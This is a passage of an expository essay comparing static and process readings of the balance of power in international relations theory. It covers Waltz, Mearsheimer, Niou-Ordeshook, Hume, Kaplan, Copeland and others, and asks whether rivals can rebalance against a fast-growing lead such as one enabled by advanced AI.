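# Balance of power as a continuing process and as a fixed configuration, and whether rebalancing can check a fast-growing lead

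## What a balance of power is, and the two ways of reading it

In international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, a balance of power is a condition in which no single state is strong enough to dominate the rest. Morten Skumsrud Andersen, in *The Balance of Power*, instead describes it as the idea that states "consciously or unconsciously strive towards an equal distribution of power" so that none of them dominates. This description combines two things that are easy to confuse: a distribution of power, which could in principle be measured on a given day, and the striving towards it, which takes time and can come too late.

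The difference between the two readings matters little while strengths change slowly, but it matters a great deal when one actor pulls ahead fast. If a state opens a lead that will become unbeatable within a year, and its rivals need ten years to arm or build an alliance against it, their countermeasures could be sound and still fail. The question is therefore whether the others will restore the balance in time when one actor's lead grows quickly. Rebalancing is the whole set of responses, intended or not, that narrow a lead after it has opened. The response lag is the time between the opening of the lead and when rivals' countermeasures take effect. Advanced AI has made this question more urgent, because some writers expect that a state or company could use it to gain strength unusually fast, perhaps enough to reach what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage,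 one large enough to allow complete world domination. The concepts for thinking about the problem come from a much older literature on states.

### The basic vocabulary

Power usually means the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Capabilities are the resources behind it, such as soldiers, weapons, money, industry and population. Having far greater capabilities does not guarantee power over an opponent, as the United States found when it could not impose its terms in Vietnam. Scholars cannot count power directly, so they count capabilities and hope these track power. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends sources including *The Military Balance*, a yearly assessment of the world's armed forces, and the economic databases of the World Bank, the IMF and the OECD. The count can cover a single region or the whole world, and the results may differ.

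In this literature, anarchy means that no authority stands above states and can command them; it does not mean disorder. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, breaching a treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality, no court or police force could make it withdraw, and Britain went to war instead. Under anarchy, states must protect themselves, so they watch each other's strength.

Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. Europe in 1914 was multipolar because it had several. The Cold War system was bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else. The Soviet collapse left one great power, and the system became unipolar. Hegemony is a position from which one actor can dominate the others in its system. Napoleon came close to it in continental Europe around 1810.

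Balancing is action meant to offset another actor's strength. A state balances internally when it builds up its own capabilities, as Britain did before 1914 by building more battleships in response to Germany's new fleet. It balances externally when it forms alliances. Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, gives an example from the Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini in *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* (2005), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Naples, Milan and Florence allied in the fifteenth century to stop Venice from growing stronger, because Venice was stronger than each of them but much weaker than the three together.

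A threatened state can also join the stronger side, which is called bandwagoning. Machiavelli, whom Nexon also quotes, watched this happen when Louis XII of France took Lombardy in 1499. Genoa yielded, Florence turned friendly, and many smaller lords and cities came to the king offering friendship. The Venetians had encouraged him to come, hoping for a share of Lombardy, but ended up making him master of a third of Italy. A threatened state can also leave others to oppose the threat, which is called buck-passing. The usual example is the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would bear the main burden of stopping Germany.

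### One phrase, many meanings

The phrase "balance of power" is itself ambiguous. In March 1952, discussing a Soviet offer to set up a unified and neutral Germany, the journalist C. L. Sulzberger wrote in the *New York Times* that the Soviet Union was trying to upset the established balance of power in Europe. He could have meant that the two blocs were equal and Moscow wanted to make them unequal, or only that Moscow wanted to change the existing distribution, whatever it was. Ernst Haas (1953), in *The Balance of Power*, began with Sulzberger's sentence, complained of "philological, semantic, and theoretical confusion" around the phrase, and sorted its uses into eight meanings. The left-hand column below follows *Session 11* (2015), a student's summary of Haas's article. The sentences on the right are invented illustrations.

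| Meaning in Haas's survey | A sentence that uses the phrase in that sense |
|---|---|
| Distribution of power | "The balance of power has changed since 1990." |
| Equilibrium | "Neither bloc can defeat the other, so there is a balance of power." |
| Hegemony | "We must keep the balance of power on our side." |
| Stability and peace | "Europe enjoyed forty years of the balance of power." |
| Instability and war | "The balance of power cost Europe a generation of young men." |
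| Power politics | "Small nations suffer from balance-of-power games." |
| Universal law of history | "By the balance of power, every conqueror meets a coalition in the end." |
| System and guide to policy | "The balance of power requires us to back the weaker side." |

The third meaning looks odd until one thinks of a bank balance, where a good balance is a surplus.

Haas also found four intentions behind uses of the phrase: to describe a situation, to make propaganda, to analyse international politics, and to guide a government's choices. His footnotes give an example of propaganda from the French writer Bonald, who invoked the balance to justify Napoleon's expansion and then, in 1815, to ask for a lenient peace. Haas also cites the historian Albert Sorel, who suspected that statesmen who spoke of balance generally wanted superiority. Haas noticed how easily modern scholars slid from describing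 a balance to recommending one. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, make the same complaint and add that the phrase owes its emotional appeal to its vagueness.

In the Soviet writing that Raymond Garthoff examined, "balance of power" rarely meant that the two sides were even. Haas reports Garthoff's totals for 250 passages that used some form of the expression. It meant a general relation of forces, especially in the class struggle, in 136 passages and a general distribution of power in 87. It meant equilibrium in 17, or about one in fifteen, and preponderance in 10. Russian has separate expressions for most of these senses, but writers blurred them anyway.

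Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, thinks it is a mistake to look for the correct meaning of the phrase and correct everyone else's use of it. Politicians were using it as a weapon in public controversy from the mid-seventeenth century, long before there were professional theorists of international relations, and in his view the theorists adopted it without noticing that it was a political slogan. His position seems right for a history of diplomacy, but anyone who wants to know whether rivals can close a gap in time has to pick one meaning and stick to it.

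Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, divides the subject more usefully than Haas, because he separates claims rather than senses of a phrase. He distinguishes balance-of-power theory, theories of power balances, and theories of balancing. The names are confusingly similar, but Gałganek (2011) explains the differences clearly in *Historyzacja pojęcia „równowaga siły” w nauce o stosunkach międzynarodowych*, a Polish article on the history of the concept.

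Balance-of-power theory makes the boldest claim of the three. Its supporters hold that something permanent in international politics, usually anarchy, keeps pushing systems of states back towards a balance. They disagree about how strong this pressure is. In the strongest versions it makes lasting domination by any state impossible, while in the weakest it need not produce a balance across the whole system.

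A theory of power balances is an attempt to explain when two or more states have roughly equal capabilities. It does not imply that such equality is normal, and its author may well think it rare. Gałganek includes in this category the power-transition theorists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who traced great wars to differences in growth rates that let a challenger catch up with the dominant state.

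Theories of balancing are about how states behave, including which states balance, against whom, and by what means. The political scientist Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was more common than bandwagoning, but that states balanced against threats, which are not the same as strength. A government may also balance for reasons largely unrelated to the international system, such as the demands of a domestic interest group.

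Every balance-of-power theory includes a theory of power balances and at least some of a theory of balancing, but a theory of either kind need not be a balance-of-power theory. Evidence that states nearly always resist a rising power would support a theory of balancing. It would not show that they succeed, since they may resist too weakly or too late. Nexon concluded that evidence was mounting against the idea that international politics naturally tends toward a balance. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a blog post about the article, he wrote more bluntly that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the four books he had reviewed. He thought a weak version might, but only by giving up the link between the pressures on states and the prediction that a balance will result.

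### The static and the process reading

On the static reading, a balance of power is the distribution of capabilities among the main powers at a given time, and that distribution explains how likely war is, which alliances make sense, and how much the strongest state can get away with. The analyst counts the great powers, compares their strengths, and derives the consequences, treating how the distribution came about as a separate question. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard work in this line, though Waltz also offered an explanation of why balances keep forming. The metaphor fits the static reading, since a pair of scales, once level, stays level with nobody touching it. Little (2007), who examines the balance of power as a metaphor, a myth and a model, gives the metaphor as much attention as the theory.

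On the process reading, a balance exists only while actors keep correcting shifts in power, so the image of level scales is misleading and a cyclist is a better one. People usually cite David Hume and Hans Morgenthau for this view. A classroom example in Nexon's Duck of Minerva post, which also quotes Guicciardini, fits it well. Of four states, A is the strongest, so B, C and D ally against it. Over the years A declines and C grows until C is the danger, and A, B and D then ally against C. The alliances and the distribution of strength have both changed, and if anything has lasted, it is the habit of allying against whichever state is strongest.

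The two readings differ on whether peace is explained by the distribution of power or by the activity of correcting it. This is hard to settle by looking at a working balance. Suppose two alliances have 100 divisions each and both add five a year, so that after ten years they have 150 each. A static reader says that peace has held because the sides were equal throughout. A process reader says that they were equal only because both kept arming, since if one had stopped at the start, the count would now be 150 to 100. Both statements are true, so the ten years of parity do not favour either reading.

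A shock shows how the two readings differ. Suppose one alliance suddenly starts adding 25 divisions a year, and the other needs four years to notice, argue, find the money and respond. When the response begins, the count is 200 to 120. The static reader can say a good deal about what a world at 200 to 120 will be like, and has an advantage here, because if war comes, the armies will have to fight at that day's ratio. But the strengths in the last year of parity did not show how long the slower side would take to respond. To learn that, one has to study how imbalances are corrected, including the delays. The two readings are therefore less like rival answers to one question than their supporters sometimes suggest. They do compete over where to look first, and an analyst who looks only at the distribution will tend to be reassured by a parity that depends on constant effort.

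Strong balance-of-power theories connect the two readings by claiming that the activity of balancing reliably produces a balanced distribution of power. Whether it does, and how quickly, is an empirical question, which can be easy to miss because "balance of power" refers to both the activity and the distribution.

### Balance is not the same as peace

Haas's list includes both peace and war, which is a reason to be wary of treating a balance as a synonym for either. The association with peace is old. EBSCO's *Balance of Power* gives the case of Athens and Sparta, whose comparable strength coincided with general stability in Greece before 431 BCE. On Thucydides' account, the trouble started when Athens tried to surpass its rival. But governments have also fought to keep a balance. One cause of the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714) was the fear that a single ruler would unite France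 and Spain. In the peace of Utrecht, the Spanish king renounced his rights to the French crown, and the treaty text, which the Duck of Minerva post reproduces, connects this with a "proper balance of forces" and with peace. The signatories may have believed that balance would bring lasting peace, but it had taken them more than a decade of war to get it.

Not every war that politicians justify as a defence of the balance of power is one. Michael Sheehan examined Britain's decisions for and against fighting between 1733 and 1756, when there was much talk about the balance. Andersen reports his conclusion that only the War of the Austrian Succession was readily identifiable as a war in defence of the balance.

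Some theorists go further and think that balance makes great wars more likely. Nexon explains their reasoning in a later post in the same Duck of Minerva series. A clearly superior state can get what it wants without fighting, and weaker states know that they would lose. Great powers go to war when both sides believe they can win, which is most plausible when they are roughly equal. This argument does not address the older case for a balance, which was that it kept states independent of any one power that sought to dominate them. A small state under an unchallenged hegemon may be at peace and still have very little say in its own affairs. If the argument is right, though, rivals who try to rebalance by closing a gap may face the greatest danger of war when they have nearly closed it.

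## The static reading: balance as a distribution of capabilities

The best-known version of the static reading is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Older realists, especially Hans Morgenthau, had traced the struggle for power partly to a human lust for it. Waltz objected that if human nature is constant, it cannot explain why there is more war at some times than at others. Keohane repeats this objection in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, the introduction to a 1986 volume of debate about Waltz. Waltz left human nature out and tried to derive balancing from the situation states are in. If he is right, an analyst can ignore most of what goes on inside states.

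### From anarchy to balancing

Waltz starts from anarchy, in which nobody has a duty to rescue a threatened state, and assumes that states want at least to survive. Some want much more, up to dominating everyone else, but the argument needs only the minimum. A state that cannot count on others for protection will turn to self-help, either by arming or by looking for allies. Once one state does this successfully, the others have to match it or fall behind. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other European powers copied its general staff and conscription, and they did not need to care about balance as an idea to do so. Balancing therefore recurs as long as anarchy and the wish to survive persist.

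Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of Waltz's book, shows how much the theory owes to economics. Firms in a market each pursue their own profit, and together they produce prices that none of them chose but all must accept. In the same way, states pursuing their own safety produce a system that constrains them all. The theory therefore does not need statesmen who believe in the balance of power. Nor does it need a "balancer", a state that keeps the peace by moving to the weaker side, as Britain often did in Europe. Many earlier writers thought that a balance-of-power system needed several great powers, preferably five, so that one could play this part. Waltz considered that a generalisation from European history, and argued that two powers will balance each other just as surely, mainly by arming.

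Political systems can also differ in how they divide work among their parts, as a country does among its courts, ministries and parliament. Waltz drops this from his account of international politics because self-help pushes every state to do much the same jobs for itself. In his account, anarchic systems therefore differ in structure only by their distribution of capabilities. Waltz expects a world with two great powers to behave differently from one with five, just as economists expect a market with two firms to behave differently from one with ten.

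### A prediction without a date

The label "static" is a little unfair to Waltz, who expected an upset balance to be restored in one way or another. His theory is static in that he compares distributions of power but says little about how one changes into the next or how long that takes.

Readers disagree about how much Waltz predicts. Keohane takes him to have deduced that balances must emerge. Ruggie thinks the theory predicts only that states will try to balance, and that Waltz is careless about the difference. Whether their strengths become equal also depends on other things, including what states know about one another, how hard it is for them to act together, and their internal characteristics. Ruggie's version is easier to defend but much weaker, since the balancing may fail.

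A prediction without a date can still be useful. Keohane suggests that American policymakers in the 1950s, who saw communism as a single bloc, could have used balance-of-power theory to foresee that China and the Soviet Union would probably fall out. They did, and Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger later came to terms with the weaker Chinese against the Soviets. But the Sino-Soviet alliance dated from 1950, and Nixon did not go to Beijing until 1972. A government that accepted the theory in 1950 would have correctly expected a split without knowing whether to plan for three years or thirty.

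Waltz's prediction is also hard to refute because it has no deadline. When critics point out that no coalition formed against the United States after 1991, a defender can always answer that it has not formed yet. Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when a disrupted balance would be restored, and he regarded this as a limitation common to theories in the social sciences. That is reasonable, but to judge whether rebalancing can check a fast-growing lead, one needs to know when it will happen.

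One passage in the book does bear on timing. Waltz contrasts international politics with an election, where politicians who had been resisting a candidate hurry to join once that candidate looks likely to win, and their support makes the victory certain. He expects states to do the reverse, going along with a rising power perhaps for some time, then turning against it when its success begins to look possible. Ruggie reports this as part of Waltz's explanation of why anarchy lasts. It also implies that serious resistance may start late, when the lead is already large. That still leaves time to check a slow-growing lead, but perhaps very little to check a fast-growing one.

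### Two great powers or several

Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several, mainly because there was less uncertainty. Two great powers have one relationship to watch, while five have ten, and each must also guess who would side with whom. Waltz restated the point two decades later in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, arguing that estimates of comparative strength become less certain as the number of states grows, and that it is hard to judge how well a coalition will hold together.

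Allies also matter less when there are only two great powers. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it needed to keep its one dependable great-power ally, and a quarrel in the Balkans became a European war. In the Cold War the superpowers relied mostly on their own resources. *Grand Strategy*, a Defense Priorities explainer (McCallion 2024), describes how the United States used its technology, especially nuclear weapons, to offset the larger number of troops that the Soviet Union could field in Europe. Both sides competed for allies, but there was no third great power whose choice could have tipped the balance. Neither superpower could rely on another state to check its rival, so neither had much excuse for responding slowly.

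Waltz also argued that close economic ties give states more occasions to quarrel, and that two very large powers would depend on each other less than five medium-sized ones because large countries do more of their business at home. This part of his case is weak. Ruggie doubts the history behind it, since Europe's economic ties before 1914 grew during a century without a general war as well as during the approach to the First World War.

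Ruggie also noticed that Waltz uses "stability" in two senses: the absence of system-wide wars, and the system's return to its old shape after a disturbance. Waltz argues that bipolarity is more stable in the first sense. Multipolarity is more stable in the second, because Europe had several great powers for about three centuries, even as Sweden and Spain dropped out of the group and Prussia and Russia joined it. Readers could easily mistake the claim that bipolarity is stable for the claim that it will last.

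In 1979 Waltz judged the bipolar world robust, but twelve years later the Soviet Union no longer existed. A more serious problem is that the modern evidence for bipolar peace comes from one case, in which both great powers had nuclear weapons nearly the whole time. Waltz himself calls the introduction of these weapons the greatest change of its kind in modern history. The long peace between Washington and Moscow might have owed more to nuclear weapons than to there being only two great powers, and we cannot separate the two effects with a single case.

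### Mearsheimer's amendments

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, kept most of this framework in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) but changed its account of what states want. In Waltz's account, states mainly want security, and too much power can harm them by provoking others to unite. Mearsheimer thinks a state can rarely be sure how much power is enough, so it does best to gain as much as it can and is safest as the hegemon of its own region. On this view, a leading state will press its advantage whenever it can tolerate the likely losses, so its rivals cannot expect it to stop once it feels safe.

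Mearsheimer also thinks that counting great powers is too crude, because the count is the same whether five powers are similar in strength or one is far ahead. He calls the even case balanced multipolarity and the uneven one unbalanced multipolarity. The leader in the uneven case is a potential hegemon, a state with the strongest army in its region and more wealth than any rival there, so that it has some chance of dominating all of them. Mearsheimer considers this distribution more dangerous than balanced multipolarity or bipolarity, because regional dominance is within the leader's reach and the other powers are frightened enough to take risks.

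He tested the idea on Europe from 1792 to 1990 by counting the years with a war on the continent that involved a great power. Such wars occurred in about 2 per cent of the bipolar years, 18 per cent of the years of balanced multipolarity, and nearly 80 per cent of the years of unbalanced multipolarity. The last figure deserves some suspicion because it rests on three periods (1793–1815, 1903–18 and 1939–45), and the first and last of these almost coincide with the wars against Napoleon and Hitler. If a period starts to count as unbalanced around the time the would-be hegemon goes to war, the dating itself will produce a high share of war years.

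Mearsheimer's account of buck-passing matters more for the speed of rebalancing. Buck-passing requires several great powers, and he expects it to be most common when power is fairly even, because one of the other states may then be able to stop the aggressor alone. As the leader pulls further ahead, this becomes less likely and a coalition becomes more likely. A state that borders the aggressor also has less room to wait than one separated from it by sea. McCallion describes Britain, and later the United States, as offshore powers that could leave balancing to local states and intervene as a last resort. McCallion's employer favours such a policy for Washington today.

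If Mearsheimer is right, the size of the lead largely decides when a coalition forms, and the states that could join it have good reasons to delay until the lead is big. He did not present this as a problem of growth rates. But suppose that rivals unite only when the leader has 40 per cent of all the strength in the system, and that they need five years from then to build a working alliance. A leader whose share rises by one percentage point a year will have 45 per cent by the time they are ready. One whose share rises by three points will have 55. The rivals behave in exactly the same way in both cases. (The numbers are invented.)

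### The complaint that the theory cannot explain change

Ruggie admired Waltz's book and wanted to keep its framework, but he objected that Waltz had built continuity into the premises and then presented it as a finding. His main example is the end of the Middle Ages. Medieval Europe had no central ruler, so by Waltz's own account it was an anarchy, but it did not consist of states with exclusive control over their territories. In an illustration Ruggie borrows from the historian Joseph Strayer, a king of France might write on the same day to the count of Flanders, who was his vassal, to the count of Luxembourg, who was a prince of the Empire but drew a French pension, and to the king of Sicily, who was a sovereign ruler but also a member of the French royal house. The replacement of these overlapping rights by sovereign states was perhaps the most important change in international politics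 in a thousand years, but Waltz's scheme has no place for it because it was not a change in the distribution of capabilities.

The scheme also lacks a source of change. Ruggie borrows the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of "dynamic density", the quantity, speed and variety of dealings within a society. When density rises enough, it can put pressure on the rules that organise the society. Waltz places all such dealings at the level of individual states and their interactions, and holds that structure shapes them without being shaped in return. Ruggie objects that they are the only ultimate source of structural change. The Soviet collapse, eight years after his review, fits this objection well. Waltz's theory could describe the result, a change from two great powers to one, but it leaves out the causes, which lay in the Soviet economy, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the politics of the Soviet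 republics.

Ruggie also reports that when faced with shifts in population, industry or technology, Waltz tended to reply that the United States and the Soviet Union were still ahead of everyone else, so nothing had changed at the level of the system. This reasoning is worrying for anyone who wants early warning, because an analyst who follows it will notice a challenger only when it joins the top rank. The analyst will miss the earlier years of fast growth from a low base, when others might have responded more easily.

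Robert Gilpin is often cited alongside Ruggie, but his criticism was broader. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he complained that scholars had concentrated on how international systems hold together and neglected how they change, and he based his own account on the uneven growth of states. He did not oppose realism, and his essay in the 1986 volume replies to Richard Ashley, one of Waltz's most hostile critics. Keohane, like Ruggie, thinks that Waltz explains change poorly. He accepts that theory should begin with the system, but thinks that the links between the system and what happens inside states need more attention.

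In *Reflections on Theory of International Politics* (Waltz 1986), his reply to critics, Waltz agreed that transformation starts in the system's parts, the states, but held that a theory of structure should still leave them out. He argued that a theory has to omit most things to explain anything, and that what happens inside states calls for a separate theory of foreign policy. Later, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he distinguished changes *in* the system from changes *of* it. New weapons, faster transport and even a fall in the number of great powers are changes in the system, however large, because states still have to look after themselves. Only the end of anarchy would be a change of the system.

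This is a good defence of the theory as a theory. An economist can explain how a monopolist sets prices without explaining how the firm became one. But someone who wants to know whether competitors can still prevent the monopoly needs to understand how monopolies form. A decisive lead raises a further problem. If one state came to rule all the others, anarchy would end, and by Waltz's standard the system would have changed. He thought that anarchy itself prevents this, because states balance against any state that comes close. His confidence therefore depends on states balancing fast enough, which his theory does not address.

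### A model with a threshold at one half

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when every state in an anarchic system can survive. In their basic model, total resources are fixed. States want more resources, but above all they want to survive. Any state or coalition with more than half the total can absorb the others. A state in danger can give up some of its resources, such as territory, in exchange for its safety.

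If three states have strengths of 120, 100 and 80, the total is 300, so it takes more than 150 to win. No state has that much alone, but any two have it together. If the two stronger states absorbed the weakest, either could then absorb the other if it held more than 150. The middle state will therefore insist that each end up with 150, so the strongest can gain at most 30 from the attack.

The weakest state can offer the strongest the same 30 without a war. If the strongest accepts, the strengths become 150, 100 and 50. The strongest then has exactly half, and the other two together can just block it. The weakest state survives, smaller than before, because the other two would not agree on how to divide it, even though they could combine against it with 250 to its 50. If the strongest took any part of the spoils, it would pass 150, and the middle state would be its next victim. The middle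 state would therefore agree to attack only if it kept everything, and then the strongest would have no reason to take part.

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable in a weaker sense if no state disappears, and in a stricter sense if nobody's holdings change either. The opening position meets only the weaker standard, because the weakest state can survive only by giving up some of its holdings. After that transfer, the position meets both standards, so it looks like an excellent settlement.

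As an illustration, this report adds a step to the example in which the strongest state grows by 5 per cent while the others stand still. This step deliberately breaks the assumption of fixed resources.

| Stage | Strongest | Middle | Weakest | Strongest against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 120 | 100 | 80 | 120 to 180 |
| After the weakest cedes 30 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 150 to 150 |
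| After the strongest grows by 5 per cent | 157.5 | 100 | 50 | 157.5 to 150 |

At 157.5 against 150, no coalition can stop the strongest state, and under the model's rules it can absorb the other two. The position was stable with fixed resources, but one small spurt of growth has made it unstable. The proof of stability is correct, but it assumes fixed resources, so it is no reason for calm when one side is growing. Niou and Ordeshook knew that growth mattered and examined it in a 1987 article on preventive war.

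The threshold of one half is only approximate. Armies with a slight advantage often lose, distance weakens an attacker, and a weaker state may care more about the outcome. McCallion also notes that nuclear weapons can deter even a much stronger conventional force, so a nuclear-armed state with a third of the world's resources could still deter an attack. Still, one half is a natural threshold for concern, because beyond it the other states cannot match the leader even if they all unite. Tom Davidson, who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, uses a one-half condition for economic dominance.

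The transfer in the example also gave up the time the other two states had before the strongest matched them. From the opening position, if the strongest state grew at 5 per cent a year and the others stood still, it would need a little over eight years to match their combined 180. At 50 per cent a year, it would need one year. Until it caught up, the other two could have attacked it together with a majority of the total. Once the weakest has ceded its 30, they no longer have that majority, and any growth by the strongest alone gives it one.

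## The process reading: balance as continual correction

The process reading concerns how rivals respond to a leader's growth. Whether they act before the leader passes the one-half threshold depends on this response. Rivals notice that relative strength is shifting, judge the shift threatening, and arm or find allies. This changes relative strength again, which restarts the cycle for everyone.

Because the steps follow one another, their delays add up. A government that needs one year to notice, two to agree that it is in danger, one to approve the money and four to build the ships has a response lag of eight years. Better intelligence could shorten only the first step, saving one year at most.

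### How each step fails

A government needs information to notice a shift in power, and the growing state has reasons to hide it. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, so in the 1920s the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. Governments can also mistakenly believe that a shift has happened. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that the United States had the lead.

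To decide whether a shift is threatening, a government has to judge what the growing state will do with its strength, because the same army can defend a country or invade its neighbour. In his 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes rulers who failed to make this judgement although the facts were available. When Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BCE, Hume thinks it was plain that Rome and Carthage were fighting for universal empire, and a speaker at a Greek congress said so at the time. Yet Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning, and then allied with him. The kings of Numidia and Pergamon helped Rome conquer their neighbours, and Hume thinks they never suspected that Rome would subject them too. Politicians also argue over these judgements in public. Andersen concludes from his history of the concept that "shifts" in the balance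 have depended more on how people used the phrase than on any assessment of material strength.

Responding to a threat takes money and agreement. States are tempted to pass the buck, or free-ride, because a coalition that stops an aggressor also protects those that contributed nothing. Hume complained that Britain was so openly committed against France that its allies counted British forces as their own and refused reasonable peace terms, expecting to fight at British expense. Division at home can also delay a response, even when the danger is obvious. In August 1941, when Germany controlled most of Europe, the US House of Representatives approved longer service for army conscripts by a single vote.

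A government may also respond without changing relative strength. Britain laid down the battleship *King George V* on 1 January 1937, and it entered service in late 1940, more than a year into the war. In *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, the political scientist Morton Kaplan (1961) notes that Britain increased its capabilities under Stanley Baldwin, prime minister until May 1937, though clearly not by enough. Germany was growing stronger too, and a rival narrows a lead only if it grows faster than the leader.

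### Versions that expect a balance

Hume treats balancing as a policy that prudent governments follow and careless ones neglect. His best example is Persia. In the late fifth century BCE, the Athenian exile Alcibiades advised a Persian governor to support the weaker side in every Greek quarrel. Hume credits this policy with prolonging the Persian empire by nearly a century, until the Persians neglected it after the rise of Philip II of Macedon. He says they neglected it for a moment, but that period lasted about twenty-five years, from Philip's accession in 359 to the invasion by his son Alexander in 334.

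Hume also praises the Athenian orator Demosthenes for seeing the danger from Philip immediately and assembling a confederacy against him. Demosthenes was giving speeches against Philip by 351 BC. The confederacy fought its decisive battle at Chaeronea in 338 BC, and Hume does not mention that it lost. Demosthenes' early warning had not saved much time, because he needed years to persuade everyone else.

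Hume thought Britain usually corrected too much, beginning its wars against France with justice but fighting on out of obstinacy. By his dates, it could have had the peace of 1697 in 1692, the peace of 1712 in 1708, and the peace of 1748 in 1743, a total of fourteen years of needless fighting. Britain paid for these wars by borrowing. Hume feared that such excesses would eventually make the country indifferent to the fate of Europe, as had happened to Athens. A government that overcorrects once may therefore lack both the money and the will to correct again.

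Whether Hume expected balancing to succeed is less clear. He writes that in Greece "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it", but admits that Rome conquered its neighbours one after another without ever meeting a general coalition. His only general assurance is that enormous monarchies decay from within, because their nobles prefer the court to distant garrisons and leave the fighting to mercenaries. That remedy is slow, since the western Roman empire lasted about five centuries after Augustus.

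Hans Morgenthau was more confident that balances form. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he argued that they necessarily arise wherever several states each try to keep or overturn the existing distribution of power, and that a disturbed system tends towards its old equilibrium or a new one. He considered the equilibrium unstable, however, partly because nobody can measure power exactly. The quality of an army or the loyalty of an ally may become clear only in a war. A careful government therefore wants a margin of safety over its rival, but the rival wants one too, and they cannot both have it, so each seeks superiority. In Morgenthau's account, this competition maintains the balance as long as neither side succeeds, but it also keeps endangering it.

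Kaplan tried to turn the process into an explicit model. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) he gave six rules for what he called essential actors, roughly the great powers:

1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase your capabilities.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that tends towards predominance.
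5. Restrain anyone who wants to organise the system under a supranational authority.
6. Let a defeated essential actor back in as an acceptable partner, or bring a lesser state up to replace it.

The first two rules make every state push for more power, and the rest prevent any state from winning outright. In 1815, for example, the victors over Napoleon left France a great power, as the third and sixth rules require. Kaplan thought the system needed at least five essential actors and a series of short alliances based on current interests. If something persistently blocked those alliances, such as ideological hatred that ruled out some partners, he expected the limits on war aims or the number of great powers to change too. The model predicts what kind of alliance will form, but not which states will join it.

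Kaplan admitted in 1961 that he could not prove that following the rules was each state's best strategy. No model in game theory yielded that conclusion, and the problem was too complex for the computers of the time. He had designed a simplified game for human players as a substitute, working with the political scientist Arthur Burns and the economist Richard Quandt, but nobody had yet used it systematically.

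He also considered that a player might at some stage gain a momentary, unpredictable advantage large enough to dominate the others. If the player did not realise this, it might go on following the rules, and the system would survive. A long record of balance could therefore be partly the result of leaders failing to see an opportunity.

### Versions that expect only a contest

Robert Gilpin based his theory on the uneven growth of states, but he did not expect their strengths to even out. In his account, a state that has grown stronger tries to change the system in its favour for as long as it expects the gains to exceed the costs. Once it stops expanding, defending its position becomes more expensive, while its technology spreads to other states and their economies catch up. Eventually the distribution of privileges no longer matches the distribution of strength. In the past, a great war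 has usually resolved this mismatch and put a new or renewed state in charge.

The political scientists Rasler and Thompson likewise trace cycles in the concentration of power to highly uneven long-term economic growth, though they add that global wars also affect growth. Conflict and struggles over leadership are more common when concentration is low, with several powers close in strength. In both accounts, rebalancing is a phase between one leader and the next, and it depends on the leader losing its advantage in growth. Rivals could therefore expect little rebalancing against a state that kept growing faster than everyone else.

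Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the direction and speed of change in relative power matter more than the current ranking. Suppose two states each have a strength of 120 against their respective rivals' 100. One has had that lead for decades and expects to keep it, while the other expects to have 90 against its rival's 130 in ten years. A table of present capabilities would show no difference between them, but Copeland expects the second to take much bigger risks.

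He calls this "dynamic differentials" theory. According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, a declining state can reassure its rival, do nothing, deter the rival, provoke a crisis or start a war. It picks whichever policy gives it the best chance of survival. The choice depends on how strong the state is now, and on how deep and how likely its decline will be if it does nothing drastic. It also depends on whether a hard line would stop the decline, how likely a crisis is to get out of hand, and how likely the rising state is to attack later. Copeland's main case is Germany in 1914, which in his view deliberately provoked a crisis because Russia was rising.

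Copeland's theory includes the leader's response to rebalancing, which the simple loop leaves out. When rivals catch up, their growth also shifts relative strength, and the leader can notice that shift, judge it threatening and try to reverse it. Copeland therefore predicts when the state that stands to lose from rebalancing will fight to prevent it, not that a balance will form.

Stacie Goddard and Daniel Nexon move further away from the idea of a natural balance. In *The Dynamics of Global Power Politics* (2016), they treat power politics as a contest over collective mobilisation, in which actors try to build their own coalitions and break up or prevent those of others. Weapons are one instrument, along with money, diplomacy and appeals to shared symbols. Their framework applies to movements and firms as well as states. Goddard (2026) lists a book on the same subject, written with Nexon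 and Paul MacDonald, as forthcoming from Oxford University Press.

On this view, the leader can act on the loop before anyone has armed against it. In 1864 Prussia fought Denmark with Austria as its ally, and in 1866 it defeated Austria. If Austria had seen in 1864 what Prussia would become, it might have spent those two years looking for partners. A leader that keeps its potential opponents apart lengthens their response lag, even if each is well aware of its growth. Goddard and Nexon offer no reason to think that states trying to build a coalition will usually prevail over those trying to break it up.

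### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, gave the loop its best-known mathematical form. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two states. They change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

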